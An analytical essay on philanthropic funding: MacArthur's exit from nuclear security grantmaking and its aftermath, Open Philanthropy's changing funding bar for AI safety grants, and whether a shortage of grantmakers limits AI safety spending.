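In February 2021 MacArthur told grantees that it would end its nuclear program. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the program, explained that they could not see how to reach its goals in the time allowed, a judgment based partly on the 2020 evaluation. The evaluation's findings explain why MacArthur gave up its goal, but not why it stopped making nuclear grants altogether instead of choosing a narrower goal.

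Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, thought personnel changes also mattered. MacArthur's new president was reviewing the foundation's priorities, and the lead nuclear program officer had left for another foundation. The board had lost much of its knowledge of nuclear issues since the Cold War. Rohlfing said that by mid-2020 nobody was left at MacArthur to champion the program, and that the foundation preferred to spend the money on climate and social justice.

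The dates fit Rohlfing's account. John Palfrey became MacArthur's president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led its nuclear grantmaking for nearly a decade, joined Ploughshares in 2020. But Rohlfing didn't claim to speak for MacArthur, which had supported her own organization. MacArthur had also planned all four of its "Big Bets", including the nuclear program, to be temporary. Palfrey said in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that a foundation must end programs to change with the times. The two explanations are compatible, since the evaluation gave MacArthur a reason to stop early, and the lack of an advocate inside the foundation probably made another nuclear program less likely.

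Grantees were still surprised, as they had been when Hewlett left. John Tierney, who directs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said he doubted that anyone he knew in the field had expected it. A good record did not protect an organization either. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* mentions a special award that MacArthur gave the association in 2011 for being exceptionally effective; ten years later, the association faced the same loss as the other grantees.

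### The final grants

MacArthur gave grantees far more time to prepare than Hewlett had. It spent about $30 million on 52 final grants, which it called the capstone. Chang and her colleagues planned to commit all the money by mid-2022, but recipients could keep spending it for some time afterward, so many would not have felt the full loss until 2024.

ORS also evaluated these grants, conducting 62 interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. About half the interviews were with grantees and half with outside experts and funders. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) groups most of the funding under four "pillars" and rates each as having made no, some, mixed or good progress.

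| Pillar | Purpose | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Bring new people and organizations into the field | $5.5M | 13 | Mixed |
| Innovate | Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3M | 5 | Some |
| Lead | Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1M | 5 | Some |
| Preserve | Give flexible support to the field's anchor organizations | $12.8M | 10 | Good |

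The "good" grade for Preserve seems generous. The pillar was supposed to help anchor organizations replace MacArthur's money for the long term. All ten took steps to raise funds, but nearly half found any replacement money, and ORS did not say how much. Most still worried about keeping up their current work. The grants seem to have given these organizations time to look for money that many had not yet found.

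Some grantees found ways to make the money last. One used a multi-year award to attract matching funds from an individual donor, and another proposed putting its final grant into an endowment that would pay for a nuclear policy fellowship indefinitely. An endowment removes the need to find a new funder every few years, though it pays out only a small part of the money each year.

A more basic problem with the Cultivate grants was that MacArthur was paying to bring people into the field while its departure reduced the money available to keep them. Grantees created jobs, fellowships and speaking opportunities for newcomers, and some alumni found posts in the field. But a few grantees told ORS that women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. ORS did not count departures, but their account is plausible, since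 recent hires often have the least secure jobs.

Two years was also too short for the Innovate grantees to produce much rigorous research. They built a more varied network of scholars and started a new organization, but most of the scholarship was still in progress when ORS finished. The Lead grantees came to better understand the views of people in nuclear energy and climate policy, but they could not overcome the distrust between the nuclear energy and nuclear security communities.

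MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should plan a program's end from the start and explain it clearly. Hewlett's experience had already suggested this in 2015.

### How much money was left

Toma, who led a network of peace and security funders, estimated in 2022 that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, with $15 million, or roughly a third, coming from MacArthur. Rohlfing cited MacArthur's own estimate of 45%, which covered only funding for civil society groups, most of them American. Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding in 2026 is likely to be higher than either estimate.

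Toma expected other funders to replace most of the lost money. Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million a year, which would leave a gap of about $5 million from 2024, or 11% of the old total. But she was highly confident that MacArthur's exit would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Both predictions could be right, because MacArthur supported some organizations that had few other major funders, and new donors might not choose the same ones. Toma didn't say how many departures would count as massive, and she was encouraging donors to enter the field.

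The yearly totals are hard to interpret. The Manifold forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?* quotes these figures from the database that Toma's network helps run.

| Year | Private nuclear funding |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9M |
| 2017 | $72.9M |
| 2018 | $83.7M |
| 2019 | $49.8M |
| 2020 | $33.5M |
| 2021 | $27.2M |

Funding appears to have fallen by 60% between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur announced its exit. Late reports and multi-year awards may account for some of that fall, since they can distort these totals as they do in AI safety. The 2021 total looks especially doubtful. Inside Philanthropy reported in February 2022 that MacArthur had recently awarded $21.3 million of its final grants. If most of those awards date from 2021, the total leaves only about $6 million from all other funders that year, which is hard to believe.

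Evidence since then comes mostly from individual funders. Longview hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grants at Carnegie Corporation of New York, and its nuclear fund still has two managers. It co-funded 10 of the 12 projects that the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers chose in January 2026. Those 10 awards total $4.5 million, including the other funders' shares. Longview also makes grants outside the consortium, so its total may be much higher, but these awards are not evidence that it reached $10 million a year.

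The consortium started with up to $10.2 million for two years. That is up to $5.1 million a year, which equals the gap Toma predicted but doesn't close it, because the money came partly from existing funders. Carnegie, which promised up to $4 million of it, was already a major nuclear funder, and Toma had already counted Longview. Only increases by those two, or money from newer donors, would narrow the gap. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization that joined in January 2026, may be one such donor.

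New money also took time to arrive. Carnegie announced the consortium in April 2025 and set a July 31 deadline in its *Call for Proposals* (2025). The awards came six months after the deadline, and about three and a half years after MacArthur had planned to finish committing its final grants. An organization without savings or other donors could not have waited that long.

The consortium's new grants average $453,000, about the same as those of MacArthur's main program, but each is for a named project, such as modeling how a nuclear conflict might escalate in space. A project grant can pay a researcher's salary, but it is less useful than MacArthur's flexible grants for keeping a communications team or an experienced director between projects. In 2022, Inside Philanthropy named the Stimson Center, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Middlebury Institute as anchor organizations.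 Of these three, only Middlebury appears in the consortium's first round, as a partner on another institution's project.

Carnegie Corporation of New York also announced nuclear grants of between $300,000 and $800,000 to 20 organizations, eight of them through the consortium. One supports a program for new nuclear security professionals. Smaller foundations can't give nearly as much. Prospect Hill Foundation's *2024 Grants* lists $75,000 for the Arms Control Association and $55,000 for Tierney's center.

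Few large foundations have joined the field in MacArthur's place. Carnegie Corporation of New York said in its 2024–25 annual report that the number of foundations supporting international security was still declining. The decline began long before MacArthur left. Persbo and Seyle cite a count of 75 such foundations in 1984 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation left in the following decade. Many organizations then turned to governments for money, but that support shrank too.

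### Whether the experts left

MacArthur's exit affected organizations differently. In early 2024, Rachel Bronson, who headed the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told Inside Philanthropy that the exit was already disruptive. Tierney said his center was stable and would adjust. Some organizations got so little of their budgets from MacArthur that losing its grants did not threaten them.

Ploughshares gives grants to nuclear organizations, but it had also received money from both Hewlett and MacArthur. A small group could therefore lose a MacArthur grant when Ploughshares also had less to give. Belcher, who now ran Ploughshares, wanted it to fill part of the gap by offering flexible funding and helping organizations work together.

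The clearest case of decline is Global Zero, which campaigned for nuclear abolition. In 2022 Toma listed it and Beyond the Bomb, a grassroots group, among the organizations leading the field in attracting new talent and taking risks. The two groups announced their merger that October, according to Salisbury CND's *Beyond the Bomb is joining forces with Global Zero* (2022). In *Consolidation and Redesign*, Global Zero said the combined organization would open new career paths and strengthen the supply of talent. It also received one of MacArthur's last grants, for bringing new people into the field.

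Global Zero, which had merged with another organization, later suspended its operations after what it called a year of "financial uncertainty and stress", and asked for donations to keep its past analysis available. It did not blame MacArthur in its notice, and the merger may have been costly or difficult. Still, Toma had feared this kind of loss, and she had singled out Global Zero for praise. She had also argued that some groups should merge or close, so the merger alone would not have been a bad sign for the field.

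Other evidence suggests that plenty of expertise remained. The consortium's first call drew far more promising proposals than it could fund, and the winners included universities and large think tanks such as MIT and the Atlantic Council. But many applications can also mean that existing experts are short of money, and some applicants may have come from other fields.

Toma was probably right that MacArthur's exit would drive people out, particularly newcomers and the staff of advocacy groups. The evidence for a massive brain drain is much weaker, consisting of a few interviews and one prominent closure, with no count of experts before and after. It is also unclear whether the loss is irreversible. Robichaud told Axios in *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) that people might look back on the consortium's launch as the moment the field revived. The consortium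 opened a *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) in April, but one- or two-year projects will give newcomers little reason to expect a career.

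## Open Philanthropy's changing standard for AI safety grants, 2021 to 2025

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, kept funding AI safety, while the large nuclear funders left their field entirely. But Open Philanthropy changed its standard for grants. It was ready to spend freely in early 2022, paused most new commitments that November, and then resumed with a higher standard. By 2025 its chief executive thought it had spent too slowly on technical AI safety.

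Much of this history concerns a portfolio that Open Philanthropy called "longtermist" until 2023, because it aimed to improve the far future, chiefly by reducing catastrophic risks. The portfolio funded work on AI, biosecurity and growing the effective altruism community, so the early figures aren't for AI safety alone.

### How a funding bar works

A funder with more money than it can spend in a year has to decide whether each grant is better than saving the money. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky (2016) compared grants with the "last dollar" that the organization would eventually give from its existing capital. The funder should make a grant now if its expected value per dollar is higher than that of the last dollar, and otherwise wait.

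Nobody knows how much good the last dollar will do. Karnofsky imagined four developments, any one of which could make it five times as valuable as a gift to GiveWell's top charities. One was that AI or biosecurity might come to offer billions of dollars' worth of good grants. If each development had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Saved money would then be worth, on average, at least 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as a gift to the top charities, even if it achieved nothing otherwise. Karnofsky called this a very rough way of thinking and expected his view to change.

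The bar also depends on how quickly extra money loses value. Where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data, it assumes that 1% less funding in a field makes the next dollar about 1% more valuable, according to Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. A simple model with two periods, now and later, uses the same assumption:

value of one more dollar in a period = opportunity score for that period ÷ money all funders spend in that period

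The score is higher when a field has more good projects. Suppose it is 400 million now and 600 million later. One large funder has $600 million, and other funders have $400 million, of which they will spend $160 million now and $240 million later. The large funder does the most good by dividing its money so that the last dollar is worth the same in both periods. Ignoring investment returns, that common value is the bar:

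bar = (score now + score later) ÷ all the money all funders will spend = 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1

Each row below makes one change to this starting point.

| Change | Bar | Large funder gives now | All funders give now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | $240M | $400M |
| The large funder's assets fall by half | 1.43 | $120M | $280M |
| The other funders leave | 1.67 | $240M | $240M |
| Present opportunities improve by half | 1.20 | $340M | $500M |
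| Later opportunities improve by half | 1.30 | $148M | $308M |
| Funders expect AI sooner, which halves the later score | 0.70 | $411M | $571M |

A funder can raise its bar without giving less. When the other funders leave, the large funder still gives $240 million now, but it has more projects to choose from and turns down some that it would have funded before. Expecting very advanced AI sooner lowers the bar if saved money is likely to be spent too late, but it could raise the bar if the last few years before such AI offer unusually good opportunities.

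### Ready to expand

Open Philanthropy recommended over $400 million in grants across all its areas in 2021. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger aimed to roughly double that amount in 2022 and triple it by 2025. They also planned to hire more than 100 people over four years.

Grantmakers were relaxed about cost in this period. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Claire Zabel described her team's funding of programs to bring people into AI safety and related work. The team's commitments rose from about $17 million in 2019 to $60 million in 2021, and by early 2022 it had committed over $65 million more. Zabel expected most of the projects her team wanted to fund to clear the bar, so the team spent less time judging proposals and more time creating programs people could apply to.

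The team also began to prioritize "time-effectiveness" over cost-effectiveness in most cases. It would spend more to save the time of grantmakers and grantees, whom it considered scarcer than money. For example, a scholarship probably did less good per dollar than career advice from experienced staff, but it took less of the staff's time.

This was a reasonable response to having plenty of money and few people, but it meant funding some much weaker projects. Zabel thought that even among grants above the bar, the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. She also worried that her team might favor projects because they spent a lot of money or produced impressive numbers.

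The best-known grant from this period helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford. Open Philanthropy agreed to it when large commitments from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder made money seem abundant. It later decided the project would not meet its new bar and asked the owner, Effective Ventures, to sell. Berger didn't think this alone made the grant a mistake. He argued that a funder with no regrets after its field's expected funding halves was probably spending too cautiously before. He did regret not objecting to the purchase, because it harmed other organizations' reputations.

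### The pause and the new bar

In November 2022 FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, another large funder of AI safety and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's own assets had already fallen, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. More people were also seeking longtermist grants. In the model above, all three changes raise the bar.

Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments that month while it decided how far to raise the bar. It still made some urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet the new bar. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, published on January 30, 2023, Karnofsky (2023) said the pause had ended about a month earlier. The pause lasted less than two months, but the higher bar affected grantmaking for much longer.

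Team leads ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since the first $1 million may do more good than the next. Karnofsky merged the lists, added some grants that FTX's funders had made, and divided the result into tiers. He chose this method over calculating the value of the last dollar because he had seen several attempts at that calculation, and none had produced advice he trusted enough to follow.

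He then considered how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend each year if its longtermist capital had to last 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5%, it could spend about 8% of the initial capital each year for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50 years. He assumed that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of all the funder's money. After comparing the cost of stopping at different tiers, and with what he called a heavy dose of intuition, he and his colleagues settled on this rule:

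| Tier of proposal | Decision | Share of the previous 18 months' grants, by value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or better | Fund | About 40% |
| 5 | Fund under some conditions, such as a quick investigation | About 30% |
| Below 5 | Decline | About 30% |

Between 30% and 60% of the earlier money would therefore have failed the new bar, and Karnofsky's best guess was 45%. He stressed that this did not make those grants bad. A commenter on his post counted 142 longtermist grants since July 2021, worth about $235 million. At 45%, about $106 million of that would have failed. The ten largest grants accounted for over half the money, so the share of applicants who would have failed could be very different from 45%.

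The new rate of spending was cautious. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it was on course to use up the capital in about 20 years. If using up the capital that quickly means spending 8% a year, Open Philanthropy was starting at around 4%, below the assumed return of 5%, so its capital would have kept growing unless it increased its grants. Karnofsky expected to increase them because he thought good opportunities would grow faster than capital for the next few years. Despite the higher bar, he expected longtermist giving to stay level or rise.

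Open Philanthropy's bar for global health grants was much easier to state. In July 2022, it suggested that it could do the most good in global health with a bar that led it to spend roughly 8% to 10% of its remaining assets each year. It later doubled that bar, and Berger equated the new one with giving someone an extra year of healthy life for about every $50 spent. When a reader asked Karnofsky whether the longtermist bar had doubled or tripled, he had no good answer.

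### Objections from critics and grantees

Applicants could not know exactly what this standard was, because Karnofsky had defined it by comparison with grants he did not name. A commenter who worked with the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship wanted Open Philanthropy to publish the ranking. The commenter said the incubator was more hesitant to start longtermist organizations than global health charities because, without the ranking, it could not tell what would win funding. Other donors could also have used the ranking to find good projects that Open Philanthropy had missed.

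Commenters from Rethink Priorities, Lightcone and two other groups offered to let Open Philanthropy publish their groups' tiers, even if they were poor. The commenter from the Atlas Fellowship later withdrew the offer, fearing that readers would misinterpret the tiers, but still wanted to know the fellowship's own tier. Other commenters warned that people would treat a rating of one grant as a judgment of the whole organization. They also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had made the list quickly and that many grants could easily belong one tier higher or lower.

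Those are fair reasons not to publish a ranking, but weaker reasons not to tell grantees privately where they ranked, since a group that knew it had barely passed could look for other donors before its next renewal. Karnofsky expected to end support for more organizations than usual but said Open Philanthropy generally tried to give them time to plan.

Other critics objected to the pace. One asked why money for AI safety should be spread over 20 to 50 years if transformative AI might arrive within 20, and suggested also planning for 5 to 10 years. Another argued that a funder who believed in short timelines should either spend its AI money now or invest it in something that would still be useful after transformative AI arrived.

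Open Philanthropy replied that it might need extra capital in a "crunch time", when advanced AI was close and the best strategy was clearer. It said even a 10% to 25% chance that AI would take longer was some reason not to spend everything early. Spending faster could make sense if the grants just below the bar were strong enough, it said, but after looking through the ranking it didn't think they were.

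The two sides disagreed mainly about how to score later opportunities. The reply is a good argument for keeping some money in reserve, but a less convincing defense of starting at about 4% a year, because a funder may be unable to hire experienced researchers at crunch time if nobody trained them earlier.

### The reviews of 2022 to 2024

*Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, about 60% more than in 2021 but less than the doubling it had planned. Berger attributed the change of plan to the stock market, and Open Philanthropy dropped its definite targets for 2024 and 2025. He also said that a shortage of suitable projects had been the main limit on longtermist spending, but that longtermist areas could now absorb more.

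By March 2024 Open Philanthropy had regained half of its losses. Berger explained that the end of the Future Fund still affected how it valued additional spending, because it had once expected that fund to give away tens of billions of dollars. Without the fund, expected future funding for work on catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Under Open Philanthropy's usual assumption, this more than doubled the value of the next dollar spent on that work.

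Open Philanthropy therefore decided to keep the higher bar and roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find enough grants that met the bar. Berger estimated that the set of such grants had been growing by around 50% a year, though the growth might be slowing. At that rate, the set would double in about 21 months. But giving in this area had not increased much in 2023, and Berger said Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly to pursue all the new opportunities.

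Open Philanthropy was more self-critical in its next review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. It had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and Berger (2025) wrote that this "rate of spending was too slow". The $50 million covers only research projects, unlike the funder's broader total of $168 million for that year.

Berger attributed the slow growth to Open Philanthropy's difficulty hiring qualified senior people and to disappointing results from its earlier technical grants. He thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable. More capable models allowed researchers to test predictions about dangerous behavior that they could previously only discuss.

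When Berger published the review in March 2025, Open Philanthropy had an open request for proposals in technical AI safety, which listed promising research directions. It aimed to allocate at least $40 million within a few months, and perhaps much more. That minimum was four-fifths of what it had committed to technical research in all of 2024. Open Philanthropy had a new technical team to run the request, after failing to find a senior outsider to lead this work.

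The call also tested whether technical AI safety had enough good projects to use more money. The funder's total for technical safety, security and field-building more than doubled in 2025, which makes a severe shortage of fundable projects unlikely. But that total combines awards from the call with other grants, so it doesn't show how many proposals the funder approved or whether they met the old standard.

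### A higher bar, donors' limits or too few staff

Besides a high bar and a shortage of grantmakers, an applicant may fail because the main donors have ruled out the subject.

| Cause | What would identify it | Evidence from 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher bar | Grantmakers decline a proposal that they would have funded before | About 45% of earlier longtermist money would have failed in January 2023 |
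| Donors' limits | Even excellent proposals on a subject fail unless another donor pays | Good Ventures left several subjects in 2024 |
| Too few staff | Good proposals wait, and approvals rise after hiring with no change in the bar | Catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold from 2019 to 2022, while program staff doubled |

Open Philanthropy recommended grants, but its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, decided what to do with their money. Berger said in March 2024 that the two were becoming more involved and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the donors' views. Three months later, Berger (2024) reported in *An update from Good Ventures* that the donors' foundation was leaving a handful of subjects that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. His forum post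 appears under "artificial sentience", which suggests that research on whether AI systems might have feelings was among the subjects affected.

These exits probably explain little of the slow growth in technical AI safety. If the foundation was giving about $750 million a year, as Open Philanthropy was in 2023, 5% would be less than $38 million across all its causes. The change could still force a group that worked on an excluded subject to close, and a better proposal would not have helped. Berger apologized to the affected grantees for the unwelcome surprise.

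Money from other donors loosens such limits a little. Berger reported in his 2025 review that funders other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. But these funders had their own restrictions, and he warned that the division of grants among causes was becoming a less accurate guide to how Open Philanthropy's leaders would allocate all the money if they were free to choose.

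The bar and the staff shortage are harder to separate because the 2023 rule combined them, making a tier 5 proposal less likely to win a grant if it would take a long time to investigate. With more staff, Open Philanthropy could have funded more of these proposals without changing its view of their value. Work to protect AI models from theft seems more clearly a staffing problem. Berger said Open Philanthropy had recognized its importance early, but for several years nobody on staff had clear responsibility for it.

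Disappointment with past technical grants could have affected AI safety more than the formal change of January 2023. A funder that lowers its estimate of what a kind of research can achieve will reject more of it, even if its funding standard stays the same. An applicant would have received the same refusal in either case.

### Whether the delay led to better grants

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy could give some of the money it would once have spent on weaker projects to stronger ones that had lost their funding, so it did not save all of that money. Karnofsky's estimate that 45% of earlier grants would have failed the new standard therefore does not measure how much the funder held back.

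Delaying some grants probably paid off financially. If Open Philanthropy's assets fell from 100 to 50 and then recovered half of the loss, they rose from 50 to 75. A dollar left invested at the low point would have grown to about $1.50 by March 2024, assuming that investment gains account for the recovery. A grant made at the low point therefore had to do at least 50% more good per dollar than the grants available later to justify not waiting. Few proposals just below the bar were likely to do so. Zabel had also argued that mistakes about borderline grants usually matter little, because such grants are by definition worth about as much as the alternative. However, nobody could have counted on the recovery in advance.

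The delay in technical AI safety did more harm. The funder had some of the money earlier and good reasons to spend it then, although better models made later research more productive and it was able to commit far more in 2025 and 2026. A researcher who started in 2023 could have been supervising others by 2026, when Coefficient Giving reported more promising projects than people to work on them. Funders also learn by making grants. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that moving quickly and giving substantial sums was the fastest practical way for the funder to build the staff and understanding it would need.

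Berger's admission is strong evidence that Open Philanthropy waited too long, because funders have little reason to invent such a mistake. But it is one executive's judgment in hindsight, and he cautioned that the results of the faster spending were not yet known.

A proper test would start with the proposals that Open Philanthropy declined or never examined between 2022 and 2024. It has not published a list of them, so outsiders can't tell how many of the projects found other donors, shrank or closed. It also hasn't said how much it could have spent on AI safety in each of those years without lowering its standards. It could ask the same grantmakers to rank its weakest grants from 2025 and 2026 alongside the earlier ones that failed the 2023 bar. If the recent grants ranked no higher, the main benefit of waiting would have been the investment return.

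## Whether too few grantmakers limit AI safety spending

Berger's reviews blamed some of Open Philanthropy's slow spending on slow hiring. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from May, Luke Muehlhauser made a stronger claim. Muehlhauser, a managing director at what was now Coefficient Giving, wrote that donors were ready to give far more than the few people who choose the grants could handle. The argument has four steps:

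1. Many good projects lack money, or would exist if someone recruited a founder.
2. Each of them takes time from a person who knows the field well.
3. Few people can do this work, and funders can't quickly find more.
4. Money that donors have set aside therefore waits.

The argument fails if the unfunded projects are mostly weak, if grantmakers could decide faster without choosing much worse, or if funders are turning away people who could do the job. Critics have raised all three possibilities.

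### The evidence for a shortage

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Julian Hazell, 2026) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if program leaders and people in related roles are included. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate in March 2026 and had low confidence in it. He had just left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. While there, he regularly saw the team reject or delay proposals that plausibly met its funding bar, mostly because nobody had time to examine them.

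Coefficient Giving also closed its request for proposals in AI governance because, Muehlhauser said, it had to free staff for other work. Through that call, it typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and applicants could complete the first form in under an hour. The closure shows that Coefficient Giving lacked the staff time to run the call alongside its other work, but not how many good proposals it missed.

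Other funders report the same problem, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. In one example, Coefficient Giving gave two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab money to start an organization. Both had other job offers, and grantmaker Catherine Brewer thought they would probably have taken other jobs if the decision had been slower.

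Grantmaking staff have also grown more slowly than grants. Hazell estimated from archived team pages that Coefficient Giving had 2 to 2.5 times as many program staff for catastrophic risks at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2022. Its AI safety commitments are on course to grow sixfold from 2024 to 2026.

Most of these sources were recruiting. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs on his own and neighboring teams, and Hazell was encouraging readers to become grantmakers as he moved to another funder, the Astralis Foundation. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the guide's author used to work there. Grantmakers' interest in hiring doesn't make them wrong, and they know their own backlogs better than outsiders do. But Coefficient Giving hasn't published figures on how many proposals are waiting and for how long, which would settle much of the question.

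The main limit on spending can also change quickly. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, a 2023 post, reported that grantmakers' main shortage had shifted within a month or two from fundable projects and people to money. Its evidence was mostly word of mouth, but the timing fits FTX's collapse and Open Philanthropy's higher bar for grants.

### Comparing grantmakers with the people they fund

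Marcus Abramovitch tested the claim with a rough ratio in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He extrapolated an earlier count to about 1,400 full-time-equivalent workers in AI safety and assumed 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organization has ten people, each grantmaker handles about three organizations. Abramovitch expected a grantmaker to manage many more, particularly since some grants are renewals and many safety researchers work for companies or governments and need no grant.

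A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, replied that 1,400 was probably too low. The grantmaker also argued that a better comparison would be with people who could work in AI safety if funded, because bringing them into the field is one of the team's main aims. Abramovitch was unconvinced because that group could include almost anyone.

The ratio is evidence against the idea that existing grantees alone overwhelm grantmakers, but it gives little indication of how long it takes to find new grantees. Doubling a field takes more grantmaking than maintaining one with the same number of researchers.

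### Money moved per grantmaker

Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving gave a lower figure in its notice for the same hiring round, which also covered biosecurity. It said that grantmakers moved an average of over $10 million a year each, and that many moved far more.

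Both figures are believable as averages. If Hazell's 30 to 60 FTE direct the $1.85 billion that the main funders expect to give in 2026, each will direct $31 million to $62 million. The same number of people would have directed $8.5 million to $17 million each in 2025.

The next table shows each funder's expected 2026 giving per AI safety staff member, using Manifund's mid-2026 staff counts.

| Funder | Expected 2026 giving | AI safety staff (FTE) | Giving per FTE |
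|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | 2 | $125M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40M | 1 | $40M |
| Lightcone Commons | $45M | 2 | $23M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200M | 13 | $15M |
| Coefficient Giving | $1B | 70 | $14M |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100M | 8 | $13M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64M | 8 | $8M |
| Manifund | $8M | 1 | $8M |

These figures are a poor measure of efficiency. The 70 people at Coefficient Giving exceed Hazell's estimate for the whole world, so Manifund must be including many who don't investigate grants. Manifund's own one FTE supports donors and regrantors who choose the projects, and the table omits the hours those donors and regrantors spend. The OpenAI Foundation's high figure depends on a forecast of grants it had not yet made.

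An average also doesn't show how much one more grantmaker would add. Coefficient Giving credits two grantmakers with recommending Redwood Research's renewal and two with recommending Epoch AI's. The two awards total at least $138 million, or about $35 million for each of the four grantmakers. A single renewal could therefore put any of them above Muehlhauser's $30 million, even though a colleague would probably have handled that renewal in their absence.

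The case for more grantmakers is stronger for future spending than for current spending. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger cited a model in which new donors would give roughly $40 billion a year to all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would add $2 billion a year. If each grantmaker handled $30 million a year, funders would need 67 more grantmakers, which is more than Hazell's upper estimate of the current number. But the share sales may not happen on time, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety.

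### Why active grantmaking moves less money

In passive grantmaking, a grantmaker judges the proposals that arrive and may suggest a bigger budget or a change of plan. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker looks for a gap in the field, outlines an organization that would fill it, searches for a founder and helps that person start it. Active grantmaking moves fewer dollars per FTE because the search may take months and fail, and because a new organization usually needs less money than an established one.

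Grantmaking that moves less money can still do more good. Suppose one grantmaker renews $30 million of grants that do 10% more good per dollar than the funder's bar. Another spends the year setting up two organizations with $6 million that does twice as much good per dollar as the bar. Compared with spending the same money at the bar, the renewals add as much good as another $3 million spent at the bar ($30 million × 0.1), and the new organizations add as much as another $6 million ($6 million × 1). If a colleague would have made the renewals anyway, the first grantmaker added almost nothing.

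Coefficient Giving moved toward active grantmaking in 2026 because it was not receiving good applications for some of the projects it wanted to fund. Muehlhauser gave as examples a scorecard for AI companies and more specialized outside auditors. He expected his team to spend most of the time it gained from the hiring round on active grantmaking and strategy. Jake Mendel, in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, likewise told potential recruits that the job is not mainly deciding on borderline applications.

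This weakens the first step of the argument. Funders may have unspent money because the projects they would support don't yet exist, and whether more grantmakers would help depends on how good they are at creating such projects. Aaron Scher objected under Muehlhauser's post that if a funder has plenty of money and few strong applicants, its grantmakers might do better to work on AI safety directly. Another commenter, Buhl, had found in incubator work that starting one project yourself is usually more effective than persuading other people to start a couple, because it is hard to pass on a vision or find an available, talented founder.

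There is little public evidence either way. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" but gave no list of organizations or results. According to 80,000 Hours, Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and Hazell's advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. The example shows that a grantmaker can speed up a decision, but the institute might eventually have started the fellowship without him.

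Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, is a larger attempt at active grantmaking. It invites founders to propose ambitious AI safety organizations, pays a bounty for successful referrals, uses talent scouts, and holds pitch days and workshops with other groups. Scouts and referrers can do some of the searching, which may let each grantmaker start more organizations. Staff still have to judge the founders, and the bounty could bring them many unsuitable referrals.

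Tailwind's team calls top talent the bottleneck. Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders are scarce too, but argued that grantmakers can find more of them by searching longer. He said much of his team's success had come from people outside its networks. Tailwind's team could test this by comparing the founders it finds through scouts and public calls with those its staff already knew.

*What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes having different people design projects and run them. Usually an applicant has to spot a gap, design a project and be the right person to run it, and the grantmaker has to judge all three. The Institute for Progress, an American policy organization, accepts ideas from people who don't intend to carry them out. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and helps look for someone to lead the project. A funder that trusted the published plan would only need to judge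 the leader. This could save grantmakers time, but designing good projects still takes people with deep knowledge of AI safety, who may be as hard to find as grantmakers.

### Why known organizations still had funding gaps

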